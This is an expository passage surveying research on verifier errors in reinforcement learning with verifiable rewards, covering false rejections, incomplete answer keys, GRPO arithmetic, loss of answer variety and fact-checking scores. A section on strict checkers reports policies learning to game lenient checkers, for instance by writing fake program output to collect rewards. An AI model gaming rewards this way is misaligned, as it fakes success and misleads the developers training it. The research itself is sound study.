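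On general science questions, the checker that Huang and colleagues used for training accepted only 47% of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 35% to 58% for such checkers. Scientific answers often contain names and formulas, and a rule written for numbers cannot match "NaCl" to "sodium chloride". For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label answers to 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, including mathematics, and tested language models as verifiers. Models trained specifically as verifiers were the most accurate, with the best reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they still rejected many correct variants. General-purpose models recognised more variants but were more likely to accept wrong answers.

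These measurements can all miss correct answers that are absent from the key. Xin started from the reference answers, and Xu and Huang used language models to label answers by comparing them with the reference. Those models would normally have marked a correct answer wrong if it was missing from the key. The finding that most false rejections are form mismatches is therefore partly a result of how researchers looked for them.

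Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked for correct answers missing from the answer keys. They re-examined a data set in which every problem was labeled with a supposedly wrong answer. Other researchers had built it from a model's rejected answers to test whether a model can learn from false labels. In a first sample of 20 labels, eight were correct. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and compared the labels with the longer lists. In total, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They traced the errors to incomplete keys, which they found for 9.0% of the data set, and to equivalent forms that the original checker had missed.

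By these figures, missing answers were about as common as form mismatches. Both percentages may be somewhat too high, because Zhu and Kang wanted to remove every correct label even if they lost some wrong ones, so mistakes by GPT-5 Pro would have inflated the count. Still, even in mathematics, a key with one answer per problem omits a noticeable number of correct answers.

### Questions left without a reward

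False rejections do the most obvious harm in training when they leave a group of answers with no reward at all, because GRPO then gets no training signal from the question. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time. A group of eight answers has a 17% chance of containing no correct one. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers at random, the chance that the group gets no reward rises to 43%. If the policy always writes the correct answer in a form the verifier rejects, the chance is 100%.

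Xu and colleagues measured this while training two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers to each. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the problems. Language models that rechecked the answers judged all eight wrong for only 35%. So for about three in ten of the problems where the checker rejected every answer, the policy had found a correct one but received no reward for it. The gap narrowed later in training.

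On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers at each step. The rate would probably be lower on a random sample of problems, because Xu and colleagues picked problems that models had rarely passed. A low pass rate can mean either that a problem is hard or that the checker rejects correct answers to it.

To correct the rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised average accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5% and added 6% to the time per training step. The gain reached about 10% on a set of problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. It is unknown how many wrong answers TinyV accepts, so training may have rewarded some of them.

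Huang and colleagues got a similar result by combining a rule-based checker with a small general-purpose language model that reviewed the rejections. A policy that started at 41.0% average accuracy reached 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone and 57.3% with the combination. The combination took 25.7% more training time, but longer training did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rule-based checker rejected more than half of the correct answers, the combination led by 3.6 points. The combined checker still makes mistakes, so these gains do not measure the full effect of false rejections.

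Some developers avoid the problem by training only on questions whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check. Discarding those questions hides the false negatives and also prevents the model from learning from them during training.

### The J statistic

A verifier can err in both directions, and a single number, J, combines the two error rates:

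J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is also the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. If J is 0, the verifier accepts both at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

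Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. They assumed that the verifier errs at random, with the same chance of rejecting any correct answer and the same chance of accepting any wrong one. On average, a correct answer then earns a reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns a reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

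Let w be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong. In the simplest case, Rad and colleagues find that w changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is 0, training has no direction, and if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. A J between 0 and 1 generally makes learning slower but leads to the same end, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". The formula also implies that a policy which never finds a correct answer (w = 1) cannot start learning, however good the verifier is.

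To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
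| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was 0, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. With a false-negative rate of 70%, it made 40% of the progress it made with a perfect verifier. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up.

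*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* suggests that generating more answers per question may not make up for errors in the rewards. In its experiment, two smaller models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with random errors in the rewards. Increasing the number of answers brought quickly diminishing returns and did not close the gap in accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that, in theory, a gap can also last when developers add a penalty to keep the policy close to the original model, as many do. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and some wrong answers remain.

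### Errors that the policy can learn to avoid

In practice, false rejections follow patterns. A checker that cannot parse interval notation rejects it every time, and the policy can learn to write an inequality instead. Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of such systematic errors using sums with decimals, so that they always knew the right answer. They first trained models with a correct checker and identified the most common formatting pattern in the output, a LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. Then they trained new models with a checker that rejected every correct answer containing that marker.

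The models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic. The false rejections delayed them, but they reached about the same accuracy as with the correct checker. Even the checker that rejected all correct answers in English, which led one model to answer in Chinese, only caused a longer delay. Its false-negative rate was close to 100% at first but fell quickly once the model changed its language, so an error rate measured before training would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

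The natural checkers that Xu and Huang studied left the trained models two to four points worse, probably because these checkers reject answers for many different reasons and no single change in writing style avoids them all. Egashira and colleagues also trained their models on unlimited new sums of a single kind, which gave the models many chances to discover what the checker would accept.

These results are reassuring about form mismatches, but they don't carry over to correct answers missing from the key. A model that learns to avoid an unreadable format does so on every question, so a few rewarded answers can fix thousands of later ones. But getting around a missing answer on one question doesn't help with the next. Egashira and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which a verifier rejects every answer in a domain and the model gets no useful signal there.

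An average error rate doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are spread across all questions or concentrated on a few. Suppose two verifiers never accept a wrong answer, and each grades 1,000 questions that the policy is equally likely to answer correctly. One randomly rejects 10% of the correct answers to each question. The other rejects every correct answer to 100 of the questions and none to the other 900. Both have a false-negative rate of 10% and a J of 0.9. The policy can learn from all 1,000 questions with the first verifier, but with the second it can learn only from the 900 where J is 1, because J is 0 on the other 100.

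The problem can get worse if the key lists a wrong answer for each of those 100 questions. If 20% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, the false-positive rate on these questions is 20% and the false-negative rate is 100%, so J is −0.2 and training pushes the policy towards the listed wrong answer. The average J over all 1,000 questions still looks good.

In mathematics, training on other problems can partly offset the harm from incomplete answer keys. A policy that learns integration from problems with complete keys will often integrate correctly on problems whose keys are incomplete. This transfer helps much less in subjects where every answer is a separate fact.

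### The case for strict checkers

Many developers accept false negatives to avoid false positives, and they have good reasons. Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers that both had a J of 0.3. The model trained with the verifier that made only false negatives reached 16.0%, while the one trained with the verifier that made only false positives reached 14.6%. The researchers conclude that false positives are especially dangerous.

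Their formula explains why this should hold for a weak model. At the start, the model was right 12.8% of the time. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones would accept about 4% of everything the model wrote. An accepted answer is then rare and certainly correct, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. A verifier that accepts all correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones would accept 74%, and most of the rewards would go to errors. With very large groups of answers, the formula gives 2.3 times faster initial learning for the strict verifier. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, the strict verifier is only about 1.25 times as fast, because most groups contain no accepted answer. (Both figures assume that all questions are equally hard.)

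By the same calculation, the lenient verifier is better once the model is right more than half of the time. When nearly all answers are correct, false rejections cause most of the variation in the rewards and obscure the few real errors. Rad and colleagues derive that the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them, where t is training time. This result counts against their finding that false negatives do less harm, though they present it as support.

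Experiments with random errors have accordingly given mixed results. On GSM8K, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. The formula would predict this result if the models solved most of the problems, which are fairly easy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a code-writing experiment with 25 combinations of the two error rates. The best average reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, but the order was reversed for some other pairs. Nearly all the results come from single runs, and the paper warns that they do not establish a general preference for either type of error.

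A better argument for strictness comes from errors that are not random. Training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier accepts. If the policy can avoid the verifier's false negatives, the false-negative rate falls during training and J rises. But the false-positive rate rises, and J falls, if the policy can produce false positives at will.

Egashira and colleagues observed this growth with a checker that accepted any answer within a certain percentage of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the wrong answers. The model had learned to get close to the right number, and the checker gave no extra reward for an exact answer, so the model's true accuracy stopped improving. Another checker accepted every response that contained the word "python". The model trained with it learned to write something like a program followed by an invented output, and according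 to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating such checkers with a perfect verifier during training. When they used the perfect verifier at one step in ten, training that would otherwise have stalled was mostly just delayed, but they needed it at every second step to prevent the collapse.

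This matters for the usual remedy for false negatives, which is to have a language model judge review the rejected answers. These judges can be led to accept wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned to be more accurate on a fixed set of answers could be more vulnerable to this when used in training.

In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi favor strict rules where resistance to such exploitation matters most. But they add that replacing a rule with a judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. Random errors that the policy can neither predict nor provoke mostly slow learning down. The case for strictness is therefore strongest when a policy will train for a long time against a judge whose weaknesses nobody has identified. It is weaker for the mistakes in Xin's audit, since a checker that ignores a trailing full stop gives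 the policy nothing to exploit.

### What rejections are worth as evidence

The case for strict checkers concerns the reward. It does not justify treating every rejected answer as wrong. Doing so can mislead researchers, as the data set that Zhu and Kang re-examined shows. Earlier researchers had trained a model on its supposedly wrong labels and found that it came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones, which seemed to show that label quality hardly matters.

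After removing the correct labels, Zhu and Kang repeated the training on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. Part of the apparent robustness to wrong labels had come from correct answers that a checker had rejected.

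The loss of 9 points reflects both false negatives and false positives, because a wrong label makes the verifier reject the true answer and accept a particular false one. The wrong labels were also mistakes that the model tended to make, so it could easily earn rewards by repeating them. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

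### Correcting for a known error rate

Developers who know how often a verifier errs can adjust the training signal instead of replacing the verifier. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. The "backward" correction rescales the rewards so that their average matches what an error-free verifier would give. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, counting each accepted answer as 2 gives correct answers an average reward of 1. The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable as J (1 minus the sum of those rates) approaches 0, because it divides the rewards by J. It also has to be applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it because doubling all the rewards in a group also doubles the standard deviation they are divided by.

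The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, f. It reweights the updates so that on average they point in the direction that correct rewards would have given. One weighting that does this gives each accepted answer f and each rejected answer −(1 − f). With f at 10%, a correct answer gets +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers, each wrong one gets −0.9. Training then makes wrong answers less likely and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones, so the share of correct answers grows.

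To estimate f during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. In a test where the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points, similar to those from TinyV.

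Both corrections assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on data in which half of the labels were wrong, which made the errors depend on the question. Even using the true error rates, the correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data. Four other improved training algorithms did no better.

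Missing answers violate the same assumption. A correct answer that the key omits gets −0.9 every time, just like a wrong answer, and never gets the +0.1 that is supposed to balance the −0.9. The average error rate can't be used to distinguish the two. A language model that rechecks rejections against the same key will usually reject the answer again. Zhu and Kang could recognise such answers only because they had first extended the key.

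## Questions with several right answers: training on a list of one

Many questions have several right answers, but training sets often list only one. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for missing answers to 49,938 factual questions that a model can answer by searching Wikipedia. They had five models answer each question 16 times. Four language models then checked whether the retrieved text supported the answers that differed from the reference, and an answer counted as valid if at least three accepted it. People agreed with 96% of a sample of these verdicts. *A²Search* found other valid answers for 19% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those in MuSiQue, a collection whose questions take several searches to answer.

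One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has recorded for several labels, so Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are both correct, but the reference lists only Warner. Other unlisted answers differ from the reference only in how specific they are. For example, one names a palace in Constantinople where the reference gives the city.

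### One group of eight answers

Suppose a policy answers the record-label question eight times. It says Warner three times, Sony once, and gives four wrong answers. The verifier awards 1 to each Warner answer and 0 to the other five, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO then computes these advantages:

- each Warner answer: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- the Sony answer and each wrong answer: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

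GRPO penalizes the Sony answer as much as it penalizes an error. If the answer key had listed both companies, Sony would have received +1, the same as Warner.

The effect is stronger when the policy gives the unlisted answer more often than the listed one. Suppose it answers Sony 30% of the time and Warner 5%. A group of eight answers then has a 66% chance of containing no Warner answer, and such a group provides no training signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula. If the verifier accepts a share p of the policy's answers, a group of G answers provides a signal with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. That is 34% here, and it would be 97% if the key listed both companies. Groups that do provide a signal usually contain a single Warner answer, which gets +2.65, while each Sony answer gets −0.38, so the policy gradually switches from Sony to Warner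 even though both are correct.

An answer can also lose probability without appearing in the group. The probabilities must add up to 1, so when Warner becomes more likely, other answers must become less likely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result by Plyusov and colleagues that correct answers GRPO does not sample can become less likely even while the total probability of correct answers grows.

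### Where training ends up

With the common penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old probability. It is 0 if the policy has not changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must not change the total, so reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

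new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that there is only one such maximum.

Suppose the starting model gives the listed answer with probability 0.5, a correct but unlisted answer with probability 0.2, and wrong answers with probability 0.3. With β = 0.5, the listed answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, and the others by exp(0), or 1. The resulting weights are 3.69, 0.2 and 0.3, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table. The last two rows show what would happen if the key listed both correct answers.

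| | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Key lists only the first, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Key lists only the first, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| Key lists both, β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Key lists both, β = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |

With one listed answer, the verifier rejects the second correct answer just as it rejects the wrong ones, so their ratio stays at 2 to 3 at any β. Both before and after training, 40% of the answers it rejects are correct.

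The false-negative rate, however, falls from 29% in the starting model to 5% at β = 0.5 and almost to zero at β = 0.1. It falls because the policy has stopped giving the second answer. In mathematics, a falling rate could be good news, because the policy could have learned to write its answers in a form the checker can read. A developer who watched only this rate would think that training had solved the problem.

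*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps some probability. The probability is never zero, but at β = 0.1 the second answer would appear about once in 55,000 attempts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes the opposite, that common settings lead training toward a policy with little variety. Its example of a weak penalty is β = 0.001, at which the second answer's probability would be about 10⁻⁴³⁵.

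Real training runs stop well before this end point. The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If it learns to search more carefully because that leads to Warner, it may also find Sony more often and make fewer errors, so the ratio of 2 to 3 could improve. On the other hand, some developers, including Zhang, Niu and colleagues, use no penalty.

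### Models trained on one reference

A direct test would take questions with several known answers, put only one in the key, and track the probability of the others during training. The closest experiment is in *A²Search*, which trained two versions of the same model on the same questions. The first, SinSearch, earned full reward only for the original reference answer. The second, also called A²Search, could give several answers at once and earned rewards against the extended answer lists.

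One of the tests was AmbigQA, for which human annotators had listed an average of 2.1 answers per question. The 7-billion-parameter SinSearch found 38.4% of the listed answers in one attempt and 39.8% in three, while A²Search found 43.2% in one. SinSearch's small gain from extra attempts is what one would expect if training on one reference had concentrated the model on a single answer.

Training on one reference does not always remove the alternatives, though. In the same test, a smaller SinSearch went from 32.8% to 38.6% with three attempts, and ReSearch-7B, another model trained on single references, went from 35.4% to 42.8%, close to A²Search's result. The amount of variety left seems to depend on other details of the training.

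The alternatives that Zhang, Niu and colleagues added to the lists also came from models trained on single references. These models still gave valid unlisted answers to thousands of questions. But searching their output can find only the answers they still give after training, so it provides little evidence of how many valid answers training eliminated.

SinSearch-7B still learned from the short key. It scored 44.4% on four collections of questions that need several searches, slightly more than one rival model with 32 billion parameters. A²Search scored 48.4%, but part of that 4-point lead may come from being allowed to give more than one answer (it averaged 1.51 per question) rather than from training on longer lists.

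### Variety also falls when every answer is listed

An incomplete key is not the only reason why trained models give fewer different answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a common correct answer can crowd out a rare one even if both earn the full reward. In their simplified model of training without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

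pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Take the same starting model with both correct answers in the key. The average reward is 0.7, so a is 0.3 for each of them. The common answer contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the rare one 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the common answer pulls ahead. It gets more updates simply because the policy gives it more often.

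Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and exponential. That seems too strong when the rewards are equal, because *a* shrinks towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift. With a penalty, the optimum keeps the two correct answers at their original ratio of 5 to 2, as the last rows of the table above show. The drawback, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, is that weakening the penalty never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one.

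Sinha and colleagues found a large loss on HypoSpace, a benchmark for which every valid answer is known. The model proposes explanations, such as diagrams of cause and effect, that fit some data. After GRPO training, its samples covered only 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers in the benchmark's three parts. When the researchers divided each reward by the answer's frequency in its group, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%.

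Something similar happens in mathematics, where researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), training raises pass@1, but the untrained model often scores higher when k is large. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe this loss at large k as frequent. One explanation is that on hard problems, rare successes are missing from the small groups of attempts used in training. These tests count only answers that match the key, so the trained models were losing listed answers too. A drop in variety after training on a short key therefore doesn't prove that the key caused it.

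Some measures of variety cannot detect unlisted answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse by the effective number of different solutions among those the verifier accepts. This definition usefully separates losing a solution from writing it in a more uniform style. But if the verifier accepts only Warner, the effective number of answers to the record-label question is 1 both before and after training, even if the policy has stopped producing Sony.

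### Training a model to give several answers

One remedy is to reward a set of answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason once and then give three different answers. The reward is based on how many of its answers are on the reference list, and it drops to zero if the model repeats an answer. For their medical test, they trained on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a data set that pairs patients' symptoms and histories with lists of plausible diagnoses, and checked for exact matches with the listed names.

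For comparison, they trained the same model in the ordinary way to give one answer, and sampled it three times to get a set. They also asked this single-answer model for three answers at once, to measure how much the prompt alone contributes.

| Training | Prompt | Correct diagnoses | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
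| One answer | Three answers | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| None | Three answers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| Three answers | Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

The paper labels the third column as the average number of correct diagnoses per set, but its formula also divides by three, which would make the column a share. The rows rank in the same order either way.

Training on sets raised this figure from 0.62 to 0.79, and the prompt alone accounts for 0.05 of the increase. The prompt also accounts for the whole fall in top-1 accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.42, since the model trained on sets gets its first answer right at least as often as a single-answer model that is asked for three answers.

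The table also contains evidence that a model trained on single answers can still name plausible alternatives. When asked for three diagnoses, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.31 for the untrained model. Without such a request, it kept repeating itself, giving about four different diagnoses on average in 30 answers about the same patient, compared with eight from the model trained on sets.

Puri and colleagues ran a second version in which the model also states its confidence in each answer. The reward subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is on the list, 0 if not). In this version, the prompt alone lowered the figure for correct diagnoses from 0.65 to 0.49, while training on sets raised it to 0.77.

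The next table gives the calibration results for DDXPlus, and lower is better for all of them. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Calibration error, first answer | Brier score, first answer | Calibration error, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.34 | 0.35 | – |
| One answer, confidence rewarded | 0.02 | 0.24 | – |
| Three answers | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
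| Three answers, confidence rewarded | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Rewarding confidence nearly removed the calibration error, both for single answers and for sets of answers. It worked less well on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary information. On those questions, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1 even though all three answers were usually wrong.

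Top-1 accuracy did not fall in the other two tests. It stayed at 0.19 on the trivia questions and rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on a programming benchmark. That benchmark grades programs by running them on test cases, so a correct program receives the reward even if nobody has written it before.

### Splitting the credit among repeated diagnoses

In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a small model to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit, of which there are usually several. Each response still gives one diagnosis, but if c responses in a group name the same correct one, each receives a reward of 1/c. The rewards in a group therefore add up to the number of different correct diagnoses it contains.

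If the key in the record-label example listed both companies, the three Warner answers in the group of eight would earn 1/3 each and the Sony answer would earn 1. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from ordinary rewards.

| | Each Warner answer | Sony answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lists Warner only | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Key lists both | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
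| Key lists both, credit split | +0.26 | +2.32 | −0.77 |

The rare answer now gets most of the reinforcement, but the method can go too far. In a group with seven Warner answers and one Sony answer, each Warner answer earns 1/7, below the group's mean of 0.25, so GRPO would make this correct answer less likely.

Sinha and colleagues' correction is nearly the same rule. Dividing by an answer's frequency instead of its count multiplies every reward by the size of the group, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor. They also cap the bonus for very rare answers. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) apply a similar idea to different methods of solving the same mathematics problem and find the largest gains when the model has many attempts.

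Zhang, Fang and colleagues tested their reward on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. Recall is the share of recorded diagnoses that appear in the model's top 30, and weighted F1 combines the F1 scores of the individual diagnoses.

| Training | Weighted F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.6% | 39.5% |
| Equal reward for every recorded diagnosis | 18.9% | 34.7% |
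| Credit split among repeats | 25.4% | 40.3% |
| Credit split, plus direct training on recorded diagnoses | 27.6% | 46.0% |

Ordinary rewards made the model give fewer different correct diagnoses as training continued, although they accepted every recorded diagnosis. The average number in a group of 16 responses fell from 2.86 at step 30 to 1.52 at step 100. With split credit, the average at step 100 was 2.89.

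Splitting the credit alone raised recall by less than a point over the starting model. The larger gain came in the last row, where the researchers attached recorded diagnoses to the model's own reasoning and trained it to produce the result. This helps with diagnoses that no response in the group named, because GRPO has no reward to split for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, still had a higher weighted F1 (30.8%) but lower recall.

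### Rewarding the probability of the reference

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, a training method that uses no verifier. It is designed for subjects such as law and chemistry, where rules for comparing answers work badly. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the program replaces that answer with the reference. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference after that reasoning. The same update also trains the model to write the reference, more strongly when that probability is high.

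To see how this relates to exact matching, let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the model's answer and y* the reference. For a given z, the average reward from an exact-match verifier is

Σ π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

In the sum over all possible answers, every term is zero except the one for y*, which is VeriFree's reward. The two methods therefore have the same average, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy because it does not depend on which answer the model happened to write.

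The argument requires that only one answer, written in one way, is correct. If two answers are correct, a perfect verifier's average reward is the sum of their probabilities, but VeriFree counts only the probability of the listed one. Suppose the reference lists only Warner, and correct reasoning about Rodney Crowell leads the model to say Sony with probability 0.9 and Warner with probability 0.05. A perfect verifier would give this reasoning an average reward of 0.95, while VeriFree gives it 0.05. Differences in notation have the same effect. If the reference is "8/5", VeriFree gives no credit for the probability of "1.6", which many rule-based checkers would accept.

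The method still trained good models. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, compared with 65.9% when a language model served as verifier. Two smaller models did about as well with either method. Zhou, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that one reference is enough to teach good reasoning. But MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with one right option per question, so its scores would not show whether the models had stopped giving other valid answers. In a further experiment, adding equivalent forms of the reference improved mathematics results slightly, but these were other ways of writing the same answer, not different correct answers.

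Rewards like VeriFree's have another weakness. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that after long reasoning, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range. The rewards in a group then become almost identical, which makes training with GRPO unstable and inefficient.

### A longer list is still a list

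If the second correct answer is added to the key, the verifier accepts it, as the earlier examples show, but it would still mark a third correct answer wrong if nobody had added it. Splitting the credit does not change this. If the key omits Sony, the three Warner answers earn 1/3 each and everything else earns 0. Normalization turns these rewards into +1.29 and −0.77, the same values as before.

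Rewards for sets of answers can discourage a model from giving an unlisted answer. A²Search's reward is based on F1, so it penalizes unlisted answers. If the key contains only Warner, a model that answers "Warner" scores 1, and one that correctly answers "Warner and Sony" scores 0.87. Puri and colleagues fix the number of answers in advance, so an unlisted answer is not penalized directly, but it takes a place that could have gone to a listed one.

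*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a reward that depends on how many answers the key lists. If the key has several, the model gets more reward for covering them. If it has only one, the question is treated as unambiguous and the model loses reward for offering other interpretations. Leaving one of two correct answers off the key can therefore train the model to avoid giving both, when it should have been rewarded for doing so.

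GX-Chen and colleagues offer a different correction, which raises the rewards of rare good answers so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. It preserves variety with little change to the training method. But it uses the original reward to identify good answers, so a correct but unlisted answer gets no increase.

Confidence training has the same limit. One patient in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* has a fever, shortness of breath and stabbing chest pain, and is coughing blood. The model's first answer was pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with a confidence of 0.45. Embolism can cause chest pain, breathlessness and coughing of blood, but the patient's list of nine plausible diagnoses includes acid reflux and not embolism. Doctors might disagree about whether embolism belongs on the list, but the reward treats it as wrong, and a model trained on enough such lists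 would learn to give it a confidence near zero. The model's calibration score would improve, because the score measures how well the model predicts what is on the list.

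## Fact-checking: true claims that the evidence does not mention

No answer key for a biography could list every true statement about the person. To grade long texts automatically, researchers instead compare them with documents, such as a Wikipedia article or web search results. These documents also leave out facts, and a verifier that relies only on them cannot tell whether a claim they don't mention is true or made up.

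### How a program checks a long text

The standard procedure has three steps. A language model splits the text into short claims, a search program retrieves evidence, and a language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used two labels, supported and not supported, and gave each text the score

number of claims that the source supports / number of claims in the text

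FActScore tested three AI systems on biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia articles. Freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported an average of 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the rarest. Obscure people probably also have shorter articles, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from ChatGPT's errors and how much from true claims that Wikipedia omits.

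Min and colleagues state that their score measures support by a chosen source, not truth in general. But they also describe the three systems as riddled with errors, and they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims to find out what had gone wrong. In 13 cases, a sentence on Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another seven, Wikipedia did not mention the claim, and the annotators thought it would have if the claim were true. One of these claims put the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her article nor the film's mentions the other. Another said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his article does not mention. The missing film credit is fairly good evidence that the first claim is false, because articles about films usually list the cast. The missing donations are poor evidence against the second, since few articles record such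 things, but with only two labels both claims count as errors.

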